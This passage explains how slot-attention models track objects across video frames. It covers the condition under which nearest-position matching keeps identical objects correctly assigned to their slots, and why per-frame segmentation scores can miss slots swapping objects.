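In 2021, Kipf and colleagues extended the method to video by using a predictor to update the slots after each frame and starting the next frame with the updated slots. A slot that represented the left-hand car therefore begins the next frame with information about that car's appearance and position, which gives it an advantage in competing for the same car's patches. The slot keeps its number, though its vector can change as the car moves or turns. In Pylyshyn's terms, the number resembles a visual index and the vector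 resembles an object file.

This continuity is not guaranteed. When two identical cars pass each other, their appearance can't determine which slot should follow which car, so the outcome depends on position and on any motion information in the slots. Liu and Lee use a condition for their videos that also applies here. If no object moves further than d between frames and identical objects are always at least Δ apart, matching each object to the nearest position in the previous frame is correct as long as 2d < Δ. For example, if two cars are 10 patches apart and one moves 4 patches towards the other's old position, it is still nearer to its own (4 patches against 6). If it moves 6 patches, it is nearer to the other's, and a slot that relies on position alone would switch to the wrong car. The same can happen if one car covers the other, unless the slot predicts where the hidden car will reappear.

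*Objects as Addresses* notes that SemanticSlots, a recent slot model, has difficulty with identical objects because it retrieves them by meaning, and that SlotContrast, another recent slot model, uses consistency over time to preserve identity. Slots therefore make it easier to represent an individual object, but whether a slot stays with that object still depends on the training.

Measures of how well the slots outline objects can miss a swap. If two slots exchange identical balls halfway through a video, the outlines in each frame may still be perfect, and only comparing the slots with the balls' true paths will reveal the error. The same comparison would work for a single feature in an ordinary vision transformer if the model processes the frames together.
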